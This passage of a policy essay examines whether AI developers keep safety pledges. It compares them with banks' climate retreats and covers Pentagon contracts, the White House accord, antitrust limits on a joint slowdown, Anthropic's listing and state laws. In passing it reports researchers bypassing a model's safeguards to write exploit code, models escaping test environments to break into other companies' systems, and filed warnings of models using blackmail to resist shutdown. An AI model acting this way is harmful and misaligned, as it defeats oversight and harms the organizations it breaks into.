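The Pentagon can still exclude Claude over the refusal, and contractors that use Claude for civilian work must keep it out of their defense work. However, the appeals court's ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government.

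### How rival developers dealt with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* listed limits much like Anthropic's, including no mass domestic surveillance and no use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI relied on existing laws and Pentagon policies to rule out the uses it objected to. OpenAI also kept control of its technical safeguards. After criticism, it added wording that explicitly barred intentional surveillance of Americans.

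Both companies said they opposed the same two uses, but they differed on who decides whether a use is prohibited. Anthropic wanted a ban that would apply even if the government considered a use legal. Under OpenAI's original terms, a change in the law or in Pentagon policy could weaken the limits without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI could still refuse a use through its technical safeguards, though the appeals court later treated Anthropic's ability to do the same as a reason to exclude Anthropic.

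xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier, according to Axios. Google had removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons a year before the dispute. The Pentagon therefore had other suppliers, which made it cheaper to punish Anthropic and reduced what Anthropic's refusal could achieve. The same competition that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pause commitment also weakened its limits on military use, but it kept those limits anyway.

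### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump extended the dispute over diversity to the government's purchases of AI with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order covers large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Agencies may buy only models that answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and do not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI". One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

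Agencies must put these principles in their contracts for such models. If a supplier breaks them and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for the cost of removing the model. The government also uses its spending to enforce the certification that contractors must sign about their diversity programs, though that rule concerns how a company treats its employees rather than what its product tells users.

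The order barely touches safety pledges and contains nothing against testing models for dangerous capabilities, guarding their weights or delaying a release. A supplier can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing the instructions and tests that shaped its model's answers, which some developers had already promised to be more open about.

Hegseth soon connected the two subjects in a January 2026 memo on military AI. He rejected models with ideological "tuning" and, in the same passage, called for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. He ordered the Pentagon to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts within 180 days. He treated a developer's limits on weapons as much the same kind of problem as a model's bias on race or sex. But the memo was aimed at limits on military use, and a developer could accept the new language without weakening its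 tests for dangerous capabilities.

### When the government wanted stronger safeguards

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before sharing two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with any foreign national, including its own employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

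The department acted because researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic found that less capable models could produce the same results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised to give the government access to future models before release and to report attempts to bypass its safeguards quickly.

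Four months after punishing Anthropic for restricting what Claude would do, the government punished it for not restricting a model enough. Both actions gave officials more control over a powerful technology, which they wanted the military to be able to use freely and hackers not to be able to use at all. That aim is compatible with a developer's promise to guard against cyberattacks or theft, but not with one that limits the government itself.

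The export controls also differ from the pressure on banks and contractors because they made it riskier to neglect a safety promise. The department kept the right to impose them again if Anthropic broke its commitments, but it did not publish detailed criteria for doing so, and the letter covered only Anthropic. Other developers could learn that weak safeguards might lose them weeks of sales, but not how strong their safeguards had to be.

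### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 is the clearest sign of federal support for safety promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a one-page text with four kinds of checks, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
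- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and does not specify what an auditor must test. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, the accord gives boards of directors a definite role, but it sets no capability level at which a company must stop.

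Trump supported these checks but rejected a slowdown. Earlier in September, after Dario Amodei called for developers to slow the pace of AI, Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. On the day of the accord, he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He also described the accord as self-policing, according to the agency's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He could consistently support audits and reject a slowdown, because a company can pass every audit and still develop models as fast as it likes.

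The accord may also have been a way to avoid regulation. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a turn towards a lighter approach while calls for regulation were growing. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027.

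Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December and set deadlines. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By the end of January, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had none. Anthropic and OpenAI had already made agreements with outside evaluators, so the deadlines are a better test of the other four companies.

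### Whether developers may agree to slow down

Amodei's proposal had three steps. The first would let independent evaluators work inside a company, which needs no agreement between competitors. The second would have developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, possibly including limits on computing power. The third would bring in other governments. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* identifies antitrust law as the central legal problem for the second step.

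As with the banks' climate targets, the legal risk comes from agreeing with competitors. Courts judge some of these agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Others are illegal "per se", meaning that the plaintiff doesn't have to prove any harm to the market and the companies cannot defend themselves by showing that their reasons were good. Agreements that only restrict output are illegal per se, and a court could decide that a joint slowdown is one of them.

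A safety motive might not help even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned competitive bidding among engineers, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be making a similar argument, since they say competition pushes them to release models before they are ready.

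Sharing information about dangers is much safer. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that this is a useful template for sharing the weaknesses of AI models but does not settle whether developers may coordinate their pace or release dates. The table applies the distinctions in these two legal analyses to four kinds of joint promise.

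| What the developers agree to do | Who decides when to release a model | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tell each other about attacks, weaknesses and incidents | Each company | Low, if they leave out prices, costs and product plans |
| Use the same safety tests or audit standards | Each company | Fairly low, unless the standards shut out smaller rivals |
| Hold back any model with a certain dangerous capability until it passes agreed tests | Each company, within a shared rule | Uncertain |
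| Cap computing power or delay releases together | The group | High, and possibly illegal per se |

The accord and the 2024 Seoul commitments mostly fall in the first two rows. In Seoul, each developer promised to set its own thresholds, which left each company to decide when to stop. The third row is the hardest case because a shared safety standard can also limit output. If only one company has a model close to the agreed capability, its competitors could gain by setting a test that model would fail.

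### The lawsuit over the slowdown

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his proposal, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now also called SpaceXAI, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that Sam Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day it appeared.

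As in the Texas case against BlackRock, the plaintiffs can point to similar actions at about the same time and a shared moral purpose. They also cite a July statement in which leading AI labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". When a company does something that would harm it if it acted alone, courts often treat this as a sign that it expected its competitors to do the same. If the developers all pause at once, their standard explanation for why they cannot pause alone could therefore become evidence against them.

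The defendants have good answers to the lawsuit. Supporting an idea in public is not the same as agreeing to carry it out, and OpenAI and Anthropic had their own reasons to pause some work after their models broke into other companies' systems. The plaintiffs must also show that a slowdown made their subscriptions worse. On 16 November a judge refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI from the rest (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that decision does not settle whether an illegal agreement existed.

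A real agreement among AI developers to slow down would probably carry more legal risk than the climate alliances did. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had comply-or-explain rules and would have affected coal prices only indirectly, whereas AI developers would be limiting their own main product. Their subscribers also buy directly from them, so developers could not rely on the rule against damages for indirect buyers, which BlackRock and State Street used against the electricity customers' claims.

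### What officials have offered

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would let developers hold certain conversations about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety, and said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

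FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thinks the combination could protect large developers from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Large developers would benefit from rules that only they could afford to follow. This is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow, but it doesn't show that their safety concerns are false.

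Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging. He said existing law could accommodate work on safety. He also offered to meet any developer with a concern, while climate alliances received no comparable offer. The department was reportedly considering new guidance.

Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, does not name the experts or say how many held each view, so its survey is only a rough guide to legal opinion. One respondent warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition.

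Guidance would help with the first two rows of the table, but it only describes when the agencies are likely to sue. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still bring cases, although a court might find the guidance persuasive. This gap is serious because state officials led the case against BlackRock and subscribers brought the one against the AI developers.

Existing laws offer some protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth wanted to use against Anthropic, also gives companies an antitrust defense when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defense. Using that Act for a slowdown would require the support of the administration, which has shown no interest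 in slowing down.

Altman said he would welcome a federal framework of safety requirements. If a law required every developer to meet the same safety standard before releasing a model, companies could comply without making an agreement with their competitors, and a careful company would not fall behind by obeying. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. A binding accord could require audits and board oversight, but each company would still decide how fast to develop its models.

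## Who can hold an AI developer to its pledge

BlackRock's climate-minded clients could take their money elsewhere, and Target's shoppers could go to Costco. AI safety pledges mainly protect the general public, and few members of the public own much of an AI developer, buy much from one or work for one. But developers depend on investors, business customers and a few thousand employees who are hard to replace, and these groups could press them to keep their pledges. Some states also now regulate what developers publish about safety.

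### Who votes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest initial offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The new shareholders got very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, sets out five classes of share:

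| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Almost none |
| F | The seven co-founders, jointly | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |

If every public shareholder voted to restore the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February, the founders could still defeat the proposal on their own.

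The trust is meant to protect Anthropic's mission. Its members have no financial stake in the company, and they choose their own successors. They cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can replace directors until the board has a majority willing to do so.

Critics have long doubted that the trust could defy the company's owners. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. Fortune (2026) reported on a legal paper that described a "kill switch" allowing a supermajority of investors to end the trust. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust after the listing. He also thinks the trust looks like a good body for running a company,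 but not one designed around AI safety.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust agreement was still secret in October 2026. One of the trust's four board seats was also vacant, so its appointees held three of the six votes, and the rules at the time let the chief executive break a tie. There is no public example of the trust overruling Anthropic's management on safety, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment while the trust was in place.

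OpenAI's equivalent is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. Unlike Anthropic's trust, it has an agreement with public officials. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. A committee of the foundation can halt a release. An attorney general can sue a company for breaking such an agreement without owning any of its shares. But the agreement can change, and an expert quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify it should the structure make its shares hard to sell.

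### What a stock-market listing changes

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" and that he was happy to do the necessary safety work as a private company, according to *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026). He seems to expect public investors to hinder that work. He also had a less flattering reason to wait, since a listing would have required OpenAI to describe the Hugging Face break-in to investors while a senator was investigating it. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*.

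The money Anthropic has promised to spend may be a greater obstacle to a long pause than its shareholders' votes. At the end of September it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It would owe much of this even if a pause left the computers unused. A pause would also worry Google and Amazon, which Anthropic can't do without. Both are among its largest suppliers, and each holds a stake worth more than $100 billion.

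The listing also makes a pause easier to afford. Anthropic already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the offering added roughly $79 billion. Together these would cover about three years of these commitments at the first year's rate, before salaries and other costs. The company would also still earn money from its existing models during a pause in training, so it could survive a pause of some months. The greater harm would come from losing customers to rivals with newer models.

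Listing also makes it easier for safety-minded investors to sue Anthropic's directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors who fail to do this, but they normally need to own 2 percent of the company, which for Anthropic would be about $22 billion of stock at the offer price. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, an amount that a church pension fund could hold.

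Such a suit would be hard to win, because judges generally accept a balance that directors struck carefully and without a conflict of interest. An investor who thought Anthropic too cautious could bring one too, but Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Shareholders who bought after reading that warning would struggle to claim that Anthropic had deceived them by pausing.

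### AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

Investors have had more chances to vote on AI at the large technology companies, which have been publicly traded for years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, faced ten shareholder proposals at its June 2026 meeting. The table shows the votes on the four AI proposals and one on climate, using figures from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The last column gives an estimate of each result without the votes of the founders and other insiders, whose Class B shares carry ten votes each.

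| The proposal asks Alphabet to | Support | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Report on its oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Disclose more about its climate goals and data centers' power use | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |

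The estimate assumes that every Class B share voted with the board, which removes about 8.4 billion votes from the "against" side and triples each percentage. If the assumption is roughly right, more than a third of the outside votes favored the proposal on training data. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed that proposal. Conservative proposals on diversity get about 1 percent, so investors seem willing to back a filer on AI even when many of them reject its politics.

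Shareholders did not ask Alphabet in any of the ten proposals whether it tests its models for dangerous capabilities or follows its own frontier safety framework. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) finds much the same subjects in proposals at Amazon and Meta, including data center emissions, training data and the effect on workers. Investors have mostly used AI proposals to ask about harms that already worried them.

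Average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. The 2026 fall was mainly because filers added proposals that attracted few votes. Support for the training-data proposal hardly changed at Alphabet or Meta, and support for a proposal on data center emissions at Amazon fell from 20.1 to 18.4 percent. IBM's shareholders also rejected an AI proposal, with 2.4 percent in favor, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard*.

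Companies can also keep a shareholder proposal off the ballot. In 2025 Amazon told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it intended to exclude twelve proposals, but four of them still reached a vote. In 2026, after the agency's staff had largely stopped reviewing requests to exclude proposals, Amazon said it intended to exclude seven, and none of them reached a vote.

A proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI may have had some effect even though it failed. The board opposed the proposal partly because Alphabet had set up a risk and compliance committee in October 2025. The site that compiled the Alphabet figures cites this as a case of a proposal moving the company. But Alphabet created the committee eight months before the vote, and the committee met only once that year, so the proposal may only have given the board an occasion to mention it.

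### Why large investors might want a pause, and why they don't ask

A pension fund that owns shares across the whole market has a stronger financial interest in avoiding an AI catastrophe than its shareholder votes suggest. Suppose 2 percent of its money is in AI developers and the rest is in other companies. A pause that halved the developers' value would cost the fund 1 percent of its assets, while a catastrophe that halved the value of the other companies would cost it 49 percent. The fund would gain on average if the pause reduced the chance of that catastrophe by a little over 2 percentage points.

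The fund would have to believe that the pause would work, which is doubtful if other developers carry on. It would also probably hold its shares through a manager such as BlackRock or Vanguard, and a manager that pressed several AI developers to slow down would risk the kind of claim Texas brought over coal. Vanguard's settlement restricts only its climate work, but any manager's lawyers would notice the similarity between pressing AI developers and the conduct Texas challenged.

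### What customers and insurers want

Most of OpenAI's revenue now comes from businesses, according to Brockman, and a large business can demand evidence before it signs a contract. It will usually ask whether the model leaks confidential data, gives wrong answers or exposes the business to hackers. But a safety pledge about biological weapons protects everyone about equally, whichever model they use.

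Suppose a bank can pay an extra $200,000 a year for a model from a more careful developer. The model reduces the chance of a $10 million data leak from 5 percent to 2 percent, which is worth $300,000, so the bank should buy it. Now suppose the developer's caution also reduces the chance of a global catastrophe by one in a million, and that the catastrophe would cost each of a million companies $10 million. That reduction is worth $10 million to the companies together, but only $10 to the bank. If the bank could get the same protection against leaks more cheaply elsewhere, it would have almost no reason to pay extra for the lower risk of catastrophe.

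Some safeguards protect a developer's customers as well as the public. A model that escapes from a test environment and breaks into other organizations' systems alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, and it should also alarm a bank that plans to give it access to accounts. The summer of 2026 was therefore a fair test of whether customers would punish a developer for a safety failure.

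Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins on 30 July, and its revenue for July to September was still $16.96 billion, 47 percent higher than in the previous quarter. Revenue had more than doubled in the spring, so Anthropic could have lost some business because of the incidents. But Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to models that users disliked, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and concerns about data retention with Claude Fable, and does not list the break-ins as a cause. Keeping records of how people use a model makes misuse easier to detect, so customers who want their data deleted may even be asking for less protection against misuse.

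Insurers could in theory ask for what customers don't, because they would have to pay when something went wrong. But they are badly placed to cover failures that hit many clients at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, it should expect about ten claims a year, costing $100 million, and very rarely more than 20. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and one flaw would hit all of them, the expected cost is still $100 million a year, but it comes from a 1 percent chance of having to pay $10 billion.

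US insurers have responded by limiting what they cover. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many of them use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that does offer cover has good reason to ask for tests and audits, but its losses are capped at the policy's limit, so it would pay no more for a catastrophe that killed millions than for an accident just large enough to use up the cover.

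Other developers are a less obvious source of pressure. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each company therefore has a reason to want its rivals to keep their pledges, but less reason to keep its own, because its rivals would share the damage if it broke them.

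### Employees

AI developers' staff have more bargaining power than almost any other workforce. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and had earned about $35 billion in the previous 12 months, or $6.6 million per employee. A company that lost a few hundred of its best researchers to competitors eager to hire them could fall behind within months.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 workers at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that called on the US government to pace the technology's growth, according to Bloomberg. They addressed the government rather than their employers, which is consistent with the companies' argument that no developer can slow down alone. Two months later Dario Amodei made a similar case in an essay with nearly the same title. He had worried publicly about AI's risks for years, so the letter may have affected the timing of his proposal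 more than its content.

An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, and giving up that money made his warning more credible. Berkowitz and Phifer write that fears about AI had "ramped up" since the resignation. Within days of it, Amodei and Altman both promised to admit outside evaluators, but the summer's break-ins and the Senate's interest in OpenAI are at least as likely to have prompted those promises. A single resignation does a developer little harm unless it attracts attention or others follow.

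Employees have forced changes when they acted together. Staff protests led Google to promise not to develop AI for weapons, although the promise lasted only seven years. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the board was gone. In the industry's clearest show of staff power, employees had defeated the directors whose job was to protect OpenAI's mission. Many of those employees were also about to sell shares at a high valuation, and the crisis had put that sale at risk.

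After Anthropic's listing, employees who still hold most of their shares stand to lose from a pause that hurts the share price, while those who have sold can afford to resign on principle. Staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. Mowshowitz finds that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares the employee has pledged to charity, which may favor the more idealistic staff. But these votes cover only special matters, and on his reading the staff cannot overrule the trust without the founders.

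### How state laws make a framework enforceable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power. Each must publish a frontier safety framework describing, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks and secures its model weights. It must also follow that framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about what Anthropic brought in every eight minutes last quarter.

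The law lets each company choose and change its own thresholds and safeguards. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore lower a target legally if it discloses and explains the change, but it breaks the law if it ignores a target that is still in its published version. The EU's disclosure rules for banks also make a retreat visible without forbidding it, but they do not penalize a bank for missing its own target.

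In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the California law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI disagreed, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Before 2026 this dispute would have been about whether OpenAI had kept its word, but now outsiders who believe a company has violated its framework can report it to an official with the power to sue.

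The California law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger. These employees can tell better than any outsider whether a company follows its framework. Unlike contractors' employees under the False Claims Act, they get no share of any penalty, so they have no financial incentive to report.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. It is uncertain how long such laws will last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

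### Liability for false safety claims

Older laws also apply to pledges. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating an earlier settlement over such promises. The same reasoning could cover a developer that advertises safety tests it doesn't run. The agency would have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, which is easier for a promise about children's safety than for one about preventing theft of model weights.

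Securities law matters more to a company once it has listed. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in its registration statement, even if the company believed the statement was true. For a false claim in a speech or a blog post, they generally have to prove that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about it, and that the claim cost them money. Wells Fargo's shareholders sued on this kind of argument over its "sham" job interviews. Shareholders who care only about the share price can therefore sue over a safety pledge, even one they would not have voted to enforce.

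People who own no shares have fewer options. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). US courts usually require plaintiffs to show that they have suffered an injury or are about to, which is difficult when the catastrophe has not happened.

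### Why a company may promise less

A company that can be sued for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Suppose a public safety promise is worth $5 million to a developer in goodwill, and the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance it will have to break it. If breaking it would cost $20 million, the expected cost is $2 million, and the promise is worth making. If breaking it would cost $100 million, the expected cost is $10 million, and the developer is better off saying nothing. At that higher penalty, it would still make a promise it had only a 1 percent chance of breaking, because the expected cost would be $1 million. Strict liability therefore tends to remove ambitious promises and leave those the company was almost certain to keep anyway.

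California's law limits this effect by requiring large developers to publish something, but they can make it vague. They can also put their legal obligations and voluntary goals in different documents. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from that policy. It gave other reasons, and nothing suggests that the law was the cause. But California could probably never have enforced the commitment, the best-known promise in AI safety, because it was in the voluntary document.

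Securities law punishes companies for leaving out risks as well as for making false promises. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to risk factors, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 pages to them when it listed in June. Anthropic's warnings include blackmail by models that resist being shut down and risks to humanity's existence. The company also told investors that it could not assure them it would achieve its purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus written for the public.

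On the day of the listing, Amodei went further than the filing, which Mowshowitz had read as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. Amodei said Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The spoken pledge is broader than the old pause commitment, but it contains no threshold, test or date. An investor who sued over it would have to prove that Anthropic's executives had not been confident the models were safe.

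## Whether the comparison holds

The retreats from climate and diversity pledges are a good reason to be wary of promises like the one Amodei made when Anthropic listed. Put as an argument, the comparison has three premises:

1. Companies gave up climate and diversity pledges when keeping them became more expensive.
2. AI safety pledges will also become more expensive to keep.
3. AI safety pledges have weaker constituencies than climate and diversity pledges had.

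If all three are true, one would expect AI developers to retreat at least as far as banks and federal contractors did.

### Whether cost explains the earlier retreats

In *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat*, Stegeman (2025) argues for the first premise, that voluntary commitments fail as soon as they threaten profits. He grants that they can set shared standards and help track progress. Stegeman is the chief economist of Triodos, the bank that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) because the alliance had weakened its rules.

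This premise fits what the banks did if "expensive" includes legal and political risk. Belonging to the NZBA became riskier after the election, and 2030 targets became harder to meet as the date approached. But that broad meaning makes the premise hard to disprove, because after almost any retreat one can find some burden that had grown. The premise helps with prediction only if the forecaster names the burden in advance.

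A pledge can also survive because leaving it in place takes no effort. About 20 banks had left the NZBA by September 2025, and all except Wells Fargo appeared to be keeping their net-zero pledges, according to Trellis' *With a key alliance in limbo, banks are risking ‘zombie’ net-zero targets*. In the same article, Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale, warned of "zombie targets", which banks leave on the books but no longer work towards. He saw one advantage in them, because a bank can more easily return to a target it never formally dropped.

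Even a dormant target can expose a company to political pressure. On 18 November 2026 the conservative group Consumers' Research asked the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, to investigate JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley. The group objects to climate commitments the banks kept after leaving the alliance and alleges that the banks use them to deny services to lawful businesses, according to Freedom Bunker's *Wall Street’s Climate Cartel Faces New Scrutiny Over “Blatant Weaponization”* (2026), an article that takes the group's side. The allegation is unproven, but leaving the alliance did not end the pressure on these banks.

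### How the count depends on the layer

By March 2025 the six largest US banks had all left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, but only Wells Fargo had dropped its own net-zero goal for financing, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Whether six banks retreated or only one therefore depends on whether leaving the alliance counts as a retreat.

A third possible answer is that at least two of the six had retreated, if weakening a target counts as retreating from it. Bangkok Post's *Why banks keep lowering their climate targets* reports that Morgan Stanley replaced its 1.5°C goal in October 2024 with a range of outcomes starting at 1.7°C.

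The choice greatly affects a forecast. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases by adding one imaginary retreat and one imaginary non-retreat to the count. If *r* of *n* companies have retreated, the estimated chance that the next one will is (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

| What counts as a retreat | Large US banks, by March 2025 | Forecast for the next company |
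|---|---|---|
| Leaving the NZBA | 6 of 6 | 88% |
| Dropping or weakening its own climate target | At least 2 of 6 | At least 38% |
| Dropping its own net-zero goal for financing | 1 of 6 | 25% |

The figures are lower partly because the count dates from March 2025. RBC and Scotiabank, for example, dropped their 2030 targets more than a year after leaving the alliance. The count shows how quickly banks gave up each layer, but it may be a poor guide to how much they will have given up by 2030.

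A pause commitment most resembles a target. It does not depend on a joint body, so the rate at which banks left their alliance is weak evidence about it. It ties an action to a measurable level of capability, and most of the burden comes later, as with a 2030 emissions target. It also resembles a bank's ban on financing coal, because both are rules about what the company will refuse to do. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs replaced such bans with case-by-case reviews, much as Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with its own judgment of the risks.

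AI developers have already retreated further on this layer than US banks had by March 2025. Four of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had weakened or dropped promises to pause by June 2026. On membership, developers have instead signed new joint promises. The prediction that AI pledges will fall at least as far has therefore come true so far on the first layer but failed on membership.

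### Why many retreats amount to little evidence

The six US banks all left the climate alliance after the 2024 election. Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025) made this point in the week JPMorgan became the last of them to leave. If the election prompted all six exits, together they provide little more evidence than a single exit would.

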